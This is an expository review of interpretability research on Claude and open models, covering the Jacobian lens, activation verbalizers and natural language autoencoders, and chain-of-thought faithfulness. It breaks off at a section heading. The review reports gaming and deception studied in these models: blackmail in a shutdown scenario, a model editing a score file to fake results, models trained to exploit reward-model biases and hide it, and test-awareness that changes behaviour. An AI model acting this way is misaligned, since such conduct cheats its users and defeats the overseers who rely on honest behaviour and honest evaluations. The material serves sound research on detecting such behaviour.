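A language model's vocabulary has far more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so some mixture of J-lens vectors can produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. Every activation consists of its best approximation within the J-space and a remainder.

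Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the activations at every token position, the model answered "6". They repeated this on 50 prompts that each had one unspoken step, and chose the replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to fit the replacement in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

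The swap might change the answer only because the vector for "ant" contains a bit of "6", so the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Swaps of the unspoken step took effect at a median of about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model looks up the number of legs after the swap. The arithmetic problem gives more direct evidence, because the same number led to different answers depending on which step it replaced. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing the 21 with 63 made 133 the top answer (63 × 2 + 7), and replacing the 42 with 63 made it 70 (63 + 7).

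Next, Gurnee and colleagues tested whether different computations use the same vector. They replaced the vector for France with the one for China in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the answers became Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, uses this example to argue that many computations read one shared representation. Over 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. But swaps worked much better on countries than on other categories. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked and none of the 48 number-word swaps did. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the tokens for number words.

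None of this shows that the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. To test that, the researchers built a direction for each concept from average activations, without using the lens, and split it into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. They ran two experiments. In one, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. In the other, it answered 90 prompts that each involved an unspoken step.

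| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's top five answers | New answer in first place, unspoken-step prompts |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept's direction inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant J-lens amounts held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space made up only 6–7% of the direction's variance in the naming experiment and 10–15% in the other. The middle column is less surprising, because the lens picks out directions by their effect on the model's output. The last column is better evidence, because the step involved there never appears in the output. Holding the J-lens amounts fixed also removed most of the effect of the remainder of the direction, so the remainder seems to work largely by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space.

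### Information that is readable but not used

A word may appear in a readout even if the output doesn't depend on it. Using eight prose passages, including one in Spanish, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model four kinds of task: naming the language, answering a question that depends on it, continuing the passage, and detecting whether the passage switches language partway through. The name of the language appeared in the readouts about equally often in all four. The researchers then swapped it for another language across the tokens of the question.

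When Spanish was swapped for French, the model identified the passage's language as French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Both kinds of answer followed the swap on essentially every trial across the eight passages. But the model still continued the Spanish passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into it. Someone who saw "Spanish" in the readout during the continuation might therefore wrongly conclude that it was why the model wrote in Spanish. The model got that information from somewhere else, possibly from the passage's tokens, which the swap did not cover.

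A model can also use information that doesn't appear in a readout of its activations. When a model continues text with lines of a fixed width, it must track how long the current line is. On 11 such passages, the model broke the lines in the right places, but almost no numbers appeared in the readouts, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties had no effect. When the model was instead asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared in the readout, and the same swap changed an answer of 46 to 65. The swap also changed the answer from F to S when the model was asked for the first letter of the count.

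### Suppressing the J-space

Swapping one concept tests only one computation, so to see what the J-space does in general, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token position across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens to make the test affect intermediate steps more than the output. Anthropic's summary overstates this by describing it as deleting the J-space entirely.

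Applying the intervention to the widest range of layers reduced accuracy to near zero on the prompts with an unspoken step. It barely affected sentiment classification, judging whether sentences are grammatical, extracting answers from a passage, or MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Performance on translation, summarising, completing analogies and writing sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

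The researchers interpret this as a division between automatic processing and flexible reasoning. The results don't fit this division perfectly, because performance fell on the quiz questions in TriviaQA but not on those in MMLU, though both test knowledge. Choosing from a list, as MMLU requires, may be easier than producing an answer, but this explanation comes after the fact. Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot predict whether any given task will need the J-space.

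### Readouts in alignment tests

In the blackmail scenario, the model works as an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. While Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, before it wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" and later "threat", "survival" and "shutdown". It also showed words that suggested a test, such as "fake" and "fictional". The researchers listed such words from readouts on six versions of the scenario, removed their vectors from the middle and later layers, and ran each version 30 times. The share of reasoning traces in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. Recognising the test was therefore one reason the model behaved well, though it still declined to blackmail in most runs, often reasoning that blackmail is wrong.

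The absence of blackmail attempts in the original runs is also a reason to interpret "leverage" cautiously. A model has to represent blackmail to understand these emails, whether or not it is going to attempt it, and the lens output doesn't distinguish the two cases. The output is a list of words that doesn't show how they are related, so "fake" might describe the emails, the user's claim or the model's own plans.

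In other cases the words fit the model's own actions more closely. In a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was told to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model wrote the false values. Anthropic researchers had also trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the reward models that score its answers during training, and to hide this from users. At the start of this model's responses, the lens's top 25 tokens included "reward" and "bias", even for questions like "What is 17 times 23?". The words never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim, and the logit lens found neither word in the trained model.

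The results from a second deliberately misaligned model are harder to interpret. This model had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and at the start of its responses to 40 ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick". But these words were already common earlier in training, when the model had been trained on documents about cheating but had not yet learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. They might be an early sign of the cheating, or they might only reflect the subject of the documents.

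Gurnee and colleagues also tried to change behaviour through the J-space. They followed each of about ten thousand partly finished tasks with a question asking Haiku 4.5 to reflect, and trained it only on the reflections, which were based on ethical principles. They then tested the model on 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one. When asked for a progress report but not asked to reflect, the trained model scored 0.07 for dishonesty on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 before training. Removing the vectors for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 and left the original model's at 0.25. On a second test of deception, removing such vectors reversed only part of the improvement.

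### Sparse autoencoders against a cheaper tool

Sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train, each feature still needs a label, and the reconstruction loses information, as it did for GPT-4. The Jacobian lens needs one matrix per layer, and on Sonnet 4.5 it outperformed the other two lenses after averaging over as few as ten texts. The extra work of using autoencoders could be worthwhile if they found much more than such a simple tool.

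Gurnee and colleagues had a language model investigate six transcripts from Opus 4.6 and judge 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had represented internally. The investigating model could query the activations with the lens, a sparse autoencoder or a verbalizer, which is a language model that describes activations in sentences. Another language model scored the answers and the evidence for them. The investigating model did modestly better with the lens than with the autoencoder on four claims and worse on one. The test is small, and it may favour tools that agree with verbalizers, because the correct answers came from earlier work with the verbalizer.

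Other measurements on Sonnet 4.5 are more favorable to autoencoders. The feed-forward parts of the middle layers amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, which would make sense if many computations read from them. In the earlier of those layers, they amplify the autoencoder features most closely aligned with the J-space even more strongly than the J-lens vectors. The autoencoder may therefore come closer to some of the directions the model uses, even if the lens is easier to read.

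### What the lens leaves out

Each J-lens vector belongs to a single token, so a concept whose name takes several tokens appears in pieces, if at all. "Photosynthesis", for example, shows up as "phot". The researchers built an extension with vectors for about 12,700 common words of any length. It recovered longer words much better, but like the tuned lens it sometimes jumped ahead to the answer. Some readouts make no sense to a person even in layers where most do, and the researchers haven't measured how often this happens.

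In roughly the first third of the layers, almost all the readouts are noise. These layers may contain nothing the model could put into words, or they may contain such content in a form that the average Jacobian fails to pick up. Another experiment measured activations without the lens. It replaced the name of a country with a blend of the embeddings of two countries, in 40 sentences and for 16 pairs of names. In the early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other as the proportions of the blend changed. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it stayed near one country and then switched abruptly to the other at some point as the blend changed. This suggests that something does change at about this depth, but the earlier layers could still contain content that the lens misses.

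Even in the layers where the lens works, most of the activation lies outside the J-space. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions could explain. Excluding features that simply trigger the next word, at most about 15% of autoencoder features were closely aligned with the J-space. Many of the features that weren't closely aligned track details such as the loop variable in a piece of code or the first digit of a page range. The swap experiments showed that variance doesn't measure importance, but the lens does miss parts of some calculations. In the problem with 4 + 17, swapping either number had essentially no effect, so the model apparently does the first addition outside the J-space and writes only the result into it.

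### Is the J-space a shared workspace?

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace in neuroscience. In global workspace theory, the brain's specialised processes run separately and share information by placing a small amount of it where all of them can use it. Anthropic asked outside experts to comment, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the two largely accept the comparison as far as the computation goes, citing the reuse of one representation in many tasks and the routine processing that continues without it. They also note that the lens was built to detect reportability, which the theory treats as the mark of shared information, so finding it can't count as a discovery in the same way.

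Their doubts are about how the sharing works. In the brain, they write, information enters the workspace all at once or not at all, and they did not think the first draft had shown this for the J-space. The experiment with blended countries was added later and suggests that the J-space does work this way. They also thought 25 concepts at a time was a lot, since people can usually hold three or four. Further tests with lists of words gave a lower number. When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read were present across all the layers, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list of 80 appeared after the model had read the first few, including words it hadn't reached yet. Many tokens in a readout may therefore stand for one idea.

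Dehaene and Naccache add that the brain probably has cells dedicated to the workspace, whereas the J-space consists of directions through the same units that carry everything else, so nobody could find it by looking for special neurons. The outside commentary relies on Anthropic's own measurements because the weights of the Claude models are not public, though the company has released the code and there is a demonstration on open models.

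One of the tests the neuroscientists proposed shows that the same word can have different functions at different depths. The model reads a sentence that implies France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and is then told to name either that country or a different one. On 63 items of this kind, removing the implied word's J-lens vector late in the network made the model less likely to say the word under both instructions. Removing it between 38% and 54% of the way through barely affected the model's ability to say the word when asked to, but made the model about five times as likely to say it when told to give a different answer. At that depth, the model apparently uses "France" to avoid saying it.

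## Can activations be translated into sentences?

The Jacobian lens turns an activation into a list of words but doesn't show how the words are related. A verbalizer is a language model that receives an activation as part of its prompt and writes sentences about it.

To use a verbalizer, a researcher runs the model under study, called the target model, on some text and records the residual stream at one layer and token position. The researcher then prompts the verbalizer to explain a vector, with a placeholder token where the vector belongs. The software replaces the placeholder's embedding with the recorded activation, and the verbalizer processes the prompt as usual.

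The verbalizer is usually a copy of the target. The copy has only received word embeddings as input, never vectors from a middle layer, so researchers either hope it can interpret those vectors or train it to do so.

### Untrained verbalizers and question answering

Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, need no training when the verbalizer is a copy of the target. Both insert the activation of a single token into the copy's computation at a chosen layer (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*). The prompt can be a question or an unfinished sentence such as "The name of the city is". Researchers usually score Patchscopes generously, inserting the activation at every layer in turn and counting the answer as correct if it appears in any of the outputs.

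LatentQA, also from 2024, trains the verbalizer on questions with known answers. For example, the target model might be instructed to talk like a pirate. The verbalizer receives the target's activations from that conversation and learns to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?"

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this training to about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions about texts, and a task in which the verbalizer predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded ones. Their verbalizers, called activation oracles, add the activation v to the placeholder's own vector h after an early layer, instead of replacing the embedding:

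h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The double bars stand for a vector's length. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. The formula stretches an activation of (0, 2) to that same length, giving (0, 5), and adds it to h, giving (3, 9). The stretching lets one oracle read activations of very different sizes.

The researchers tested the oracles on models that keep secrets. One test used 20 models trained to give hints about a secret word without outputting it. The oracle's training included no activations from these models, but it identified the word with 21% accuracy, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that follow a hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the earlier method 52%. On one of the three kinds of secret, the oracle did worse than a method that doesn't read activations but makes the model continue a sentence that begins with something like "The secret is".

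An activation oracle answers only the questions somebody thinks to ask, and the question may suggest an answer. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), oracles are also hard to evaluate because they may work out the original text and answer from that.

### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced a verbalizer that needs neither questions nor known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models. The verbalizer turns an activation into an explanation of up to about 500 tokens, and the reconstructor produces an estimate of the original activation from the explanation alone. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model cut off after the layer under study, with an added matrix and bias that convert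 its last vector into the estimate.

Training tries to make the reconstruction error small:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, scaled to length 1, z is the explanation that the verbalizer wrote for it, and AR(z) is the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The vector h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always produced h̄, whatever the explanation, would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1.

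Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each activation to the average is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The reconstructor produces (0.96, 0.28) for the first activation and (0.6, 0.8) for the second.

| Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.08 |
| (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.40 |

The average error is 0.24, so the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.5 = 0.52.

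An untrained copy of the target writes nonsense when it receives an activation, so training begins with a warm start. The researchers cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. Opus 4.5 saw only the text, so the summaries are educated guesses about the activations. After the warm start, the FVE was typically 0.3–0.4.

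The next stage is reinforcement learning. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, the reconstructor converts each one back into an activation, and training makes the explanations that give smaller reconstruction errors more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same explanations by ordinary regression. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from the style it had after the warm start. The FVE rose to 0.6–0.8 for the three Claude models in the study.

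The method takes a lot of compute. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Reading every token also becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### Why good reconstructions can come from false sentences

The loss measures how closely the reconstructed vector matches the original, not whether the sentence is true. In the example with two activations, the verbalizer could write "rabbit" for (1, 0) and "mouse" for (0, 1), or the other way round, and the FVE would be the same as long as the reconstructor had learned the same convention. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that an explanation can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still describe it wrongly.

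The explanations don't seem to be written in a private code shared by the two models. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly. The warm start probably helps, because in early runs without one, some verbalizers produced garbled text even as the FVE rose.

False details are a bigger problem. In one example from *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the source text gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gives "Kristopher Ellis" and two other invented names. A reconstructor could still extract from this explanation that the text is about someone's real name, which may be most of the information required to reconstruct the activation.

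Lek and colleagues tested the four open-model NLAs that Anthropic released. The source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims in the NLAs' explanations, and these claims took up more than half of the words. Yet a language model given only the explanation picked the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The share of false claims may be lower, since a correct description of the target model's prediction of what comes next could count as unsupported.

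Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations were right more often about a text's theme than about names or quotations, and that false claims were usually related to the text's subject. For example, the explanation for a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for repeated themes in the explanations and give little weight to single statements.

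The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with further training. The researchers had expected it to fall, because deleting a true claim from an explanation harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. In three NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained themselves, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured how weakly the reconstruction error penalises a single false statement. The study took explanations from one released NLA, treated them as true, and used the reconstructor to convert them and their alternatives into vectors. It then checked which vector was closer to the real activation. The original explanation was closer than explanations of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It was closer than a copy with one claim made false only 60.2% of the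 time in a sample of 35, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Some of the originals probably contained false claims too, so the test may understate what the reconstructor can detect. A human reader is less able to detect false claims, because a person can't compare the sentences with the activation at all.

Training can reward truth directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final phase of training in which a language model rewarded claims that the text confirmed and penalised those it contradicted. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. However, when they used the reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged. The reward also covers only statements about the text, so it can't directly correct a false statement about the model's reasoning.

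### Editing an explanation

If an explanation is right, changing it should change the target model's behaviour in a predictable way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, the explanations mentioned a rabbit, and the model usually ended its second line with "rabbit". The researchers then edited the explanation, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation at the line break.

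The edit worked about half the time. When it was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at a different layer.

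This experiment shows that the reconstructor can convert "mouse instead of rabbit" into a direction that Opus 4.6 uses. It is weaker evidence about the verbalizer, because adding that direction might produce a mouse even if the model had not planned on a rabbit.

The researchers also tried an edit that didn't contain the desired output. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanations and added the resulting direction at a single token. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random direction did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation described a belief that affected the choice. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the added direction acts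 like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. The behaviour is also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Checking explanations against other evidence

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian, and the explanations of its activations had referred to Russian long before it wrote any. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the references began before that word. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

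The same thing happened in four other transcripts, with Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language the model would later answer in and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is the most convincing of the case studies, because the explanations led to a specific guess that the researchers could check without using the NLA.

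In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem to solve with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the explanations, it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and later relied on it. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributes to an output, showed the same thing. The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers did not conclude that it had planned to deceive.

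### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model may recognise a safety test and behave better as a result, without mentioning the test in its text. In a version of the blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail anyone and wrote nothing about a test, but an explanation of its activations described the situation as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took explanations at 50 random tokens of each response. They counted the transcript as aware if a language model found a reference to being tested in any of those explanations. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the tested model never mentioned a test in its text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26%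 for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai.

No one can directly verify whether a model represented a situation as a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It did when they added or subtracted a direction built by comparing prompts that mention testing with prompts that don't. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on all of them, although some differences were within noise.

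Šekrst and Geld object that the same results would appear if the activations represented only that a prompt looks artificial or has the format of a benchmark. Some excerpts support this objection. One that was counted as showing awareness mentions only that the task is consistent with the format of SWE-bench. A model that recognises a benchmark's format has reason to suspect a test, but it could represent the format without representing that suspicion.

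The measure also misses cases. In the blackmail evaluation, the model's text mentioned a test more often than the explanations did, and even explanations at tokens right next to such a mention didn't refer to a test. The rates can be useful for comparing evaluations, but they don't show how often the model suspects a test.

### The auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether an NLA helps an investigator find a planted flaw. The target was a version of Haiku 3.5 whose training data included documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper. The paper lists 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it did.

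The investigator was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Depending on the condition, it could talk to the target, read the target's activations with an NLA or a sparse autoencoder, and search the target's training data. Both tools were trained only on ordinary text that did not include the fictional documents.

To win, the agent had to show that the target knew its behaviours were documented biases of reward models. Finding a behaviour, such as putting chocolate in recipes, was not enough. Opus 4.6 graded the reports using a rubric that the researchers adjusted until Opus's grades matched theirs on 22 reports. They had extended an earlier rubric to give more credit for evidence from activations, which seems fair given the goal but also favours agents with an NLA.

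| Training data the agent could search | Effect of the NLA | Effect of the sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Success in 12–15% of runs, compared with under 3% without it | No reliable improvement |
| All stages of training | Higher success rate | No reliable improvement |
| Only the first stage, with the fictional documents | No benefit, because searching alone worked well | No reliable improvement |

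In a typical successful run without training data, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, read the explanations across the response, and found that they described the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them.

The agents therefore sometimes found something by reading activations that they almost always missed by talking to the target, but they still failed in at least 85% of these runs. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found, so it mainly helped them explain behaviours they had already seen. When the agents could search only the first-stage data, ordinary text search made the NLA unnecessary.

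### Predicting behaviour without a planted flaw

Planted secrets may be easier to read than the causes of ordinary behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected unexpected behaviours from real conversations and measured which changes to the prompt affected them. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one.

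Agents then received the original transcript and a proposed change, and had to judge whether the change would affect the behaviour. Some could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. For both target models, agents with any of these tools did no better than agents with only the transcript. The tools changed the agents' answers, but helpful and misleading readings cancelled out. The NLA's explanations usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the changes that affected the behaviour.

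Better reconstruction may not fix this. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that reconstructing activations more accurately does not necessarily reproduce behaviour more accurately.

Bazzani and Mossing found a case in which explanations of activations were more useful than the text itself. They asked the small model Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of the 32 ways they phrased the question, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the document. The activations apparently contained information that the model couldn't report when asked directly. However, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the document alone than Qwen3-8B was with either input, so the text did contain the clues.

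### Reading the model or reading its input

Li and colleagues argue that good answers from a verbalizer may reveal nothing about the target model beyond its input text. They call information privileged if someone can get it from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. Earlier studies had tested verbalizers on simple facts, such as the currency of the United States. Li and colleagues compared Patchscopes and a verbalizer trained on LatentQA with a baseline in which the same language model read the text and the question but received no activations. The table gives the average accuracy over six kinds of fact.

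| Model | Trained on LatentQA | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The verbalizers never did better on average than the baseline, so these questions can't show that a verbalizer provides privileged information.

The baseline had the original text, whereas a verbalizer has only activations, so Li and colleagues tested whether the text could be recovered from them. They trained another model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the input from Llama 3's activations at layer 15. They then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama 3, which answered the questions without seeing any activations. When the reconstruction used activations from every token, accuracy also averaged 0.64 over the six kinds of fact. This fits a theorem, covered in a later section, that a transformer's activations determine its input.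 A verbalizer could be doing something similar in a single step, working out the text and then answering from its own knowledge.

To test whether a verbalizer uses the target model's knowledge or its own, Li and colleagues invented people with favourite foods, sports and other attributes, and trained the target on biographies that the verbalizer had not seen. When the attributes fitted stereotypes about the people's names, the LatentQA verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, this fell to 3%. When both the people and the attributes were fantasy, neither LatentQA nor the other method tested answered any question correctly.

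Another experiment reversed the mismatch, pairing a verbalizer that had learned the facts about the fantasy people with a target that hadn't. A faithful description of the target's activations would contain none of those facts, but the LatentQA verbalizer gave the "right" answer 12–45% of the time, depending on the attribute, and those answers must have come from the verbalizer itself.

The zero scores on the fantasy people are harder to interpret. In a later version of the test, with more people and at most ten possible answers per attribute, a linear probe on the target's activations was right only 18–38% of the time. The facts may have been hard to find in those activations by any method, so a verbalizer could fail to report them without being unfaithful. The reversed test doesn't have this problem, so it supports the objection more strongly.

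### How far the autoencoder results answer the objection

The tests that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to track the NLAs' progress during training don't establish whether the explanations reveal anything that can't be inferred from the text. They acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all of them. The auditing game provides better evidence, because agents that could only talk to the target hardly ever won. The explanations helped uncover a fact about the target that was in neither the conversation nor the NLA's training text.

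But the game doesn't rule out that the verbalizer was using its own knowledge. The researchers made it from a copy of the target, so its weights already held what the target had learned from the fictional documents. It might have mentioned biases of reward models even if the activation represented only chocolate in a recipe. This might not matter to an auditor, since the target has the same knowledge and the verbalizer's report would still be correct, but it matters for the claim that the target was representing these biases while it wrote the recipe. Running the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help separate the two explanations.

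One result does suggest that the activations contributed. NLAs trained at a later layer of the same target often mentioned specific biases but did not mention reward models. Earlier research with sparse autoencoders also found no features for reward-model bias in the later layers. If the verbalizer had relied only on its own memory, the choice of layer should have mattered less.

The language-switching case leaves a similar doubt. The explanations correctly predicted five different languages, which is unlikely if they were invented. But Anthropic usually makes its verbalizers from early versions of the Claude models, and such a version might share the target model's tendency to mistake an English speaker for a Russian.

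Activation oracles provide clearer evidence on this point, although they aren't autoencoders. The oracle that named secret words came from the original model and had never learned the secrets, so its 21% accuracy shows that a verbalizer can sometimes report information that the target learned and the verbalizer didn't. The secret word may be an easy case, because the target has to keep using it to give hints, whereas it might never have needed an invented person's favourite food while processing the text.

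## Does a model's written reasoning describe its computation?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Each token becomes input for the next, so later tokens can depend on earlier ones, much as a person doing long division depends on the figures already on the page. When the model uses the trace this way, the trace is part of the computation. But a model can also write a trace after its activations have settled the answer, in which case the trace is only a report of how the model got there and may or may not be accurate.

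### An explanation after the answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Two parallel pathways combined to produce 95. One estimated the sum, and the other determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its explanation described a different method, which was to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

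Carrying is a correct way to add, but the traced circuits don't use it. The model's training text contains many explanations of carrying, so it can write one however it adds. The evidence for the two pathways is indirect, because the researchers found them in a more readable stand-in for the model and then checked them with interventions. The case also doesn't show what would happen if Haiku wrote out the carrying before the answer, since those digits would then be part of its input.

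### When the answer depends on the written steps

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can perform before producing the next token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can continue from there. A task that takes more steps than the layers can perform therefore requires written reasoning, and an error in that reasoning should lead to a wrong answer.

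Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested this on 25 models with public weights. Each problem gives the positions of four letters in four boxes and a list of swaps, and the model writes out all four positions after every swap. Xin then replaced one of the model's written steps with a wrong arrangement and let the model continue. A short example, starting from A B C D, looks like this:

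| Swap | Correct positions | Positions after an inserted error |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes 1 and 2 | B A C D | C A B D (inserted) |
| Boxes 2 and 3 | B C A D | C B A D |
| Boxes 3 and 4 | B C D A | C B D A |

A model that relies on its text will answer C B D A, while one that has tracked the boxes internally could ignore the inserted line and answer B C D A. The next table gives the results for five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Guessing would be right 4% of the time.

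| Parameters | Right without written steps, two swaps | Right without written steps, four or more swaps | Answer follows the inserted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9% | 4% | 18% |
| 1.7 billion | 23% | 5% | 85% |
| 4 billion | 46% | 5% | 91% |
| 8 billion | 45% | 5% | 94% |
| 14 billion | 58% | 4% | over 99% |

Even the largest model did no better than chance on problems with four or more swaps unless it wrote out its steps, in which case it solved nearly every problem, including those with 24 swaps. The models rarely detected the inserted errors, and none of the 25 models returned to the correct positions in more than 6% of cases.

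Small models follow the error less often partly because they can't carry out the swaps reliably. But when Xin counted only the problems where a model's own steps were right up to the edit, the share in which the model followed the error still rose with size, from 44% to over 99%. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, changed this share by no more than about 2 points in the three larger sizes.

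The result may not hold for tasks that a model can do without a trace. A 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues, which Xin cites, found that larger models depended less on their traces in many ordinary tasks. A plausible reason is that larger models can answer more of those questions directly. Even in the box task, the trace is incomplete, because it lists the positions after every swap but doesn't show how the layers compute each swap.

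### Answers that are decodable before the trace gives them

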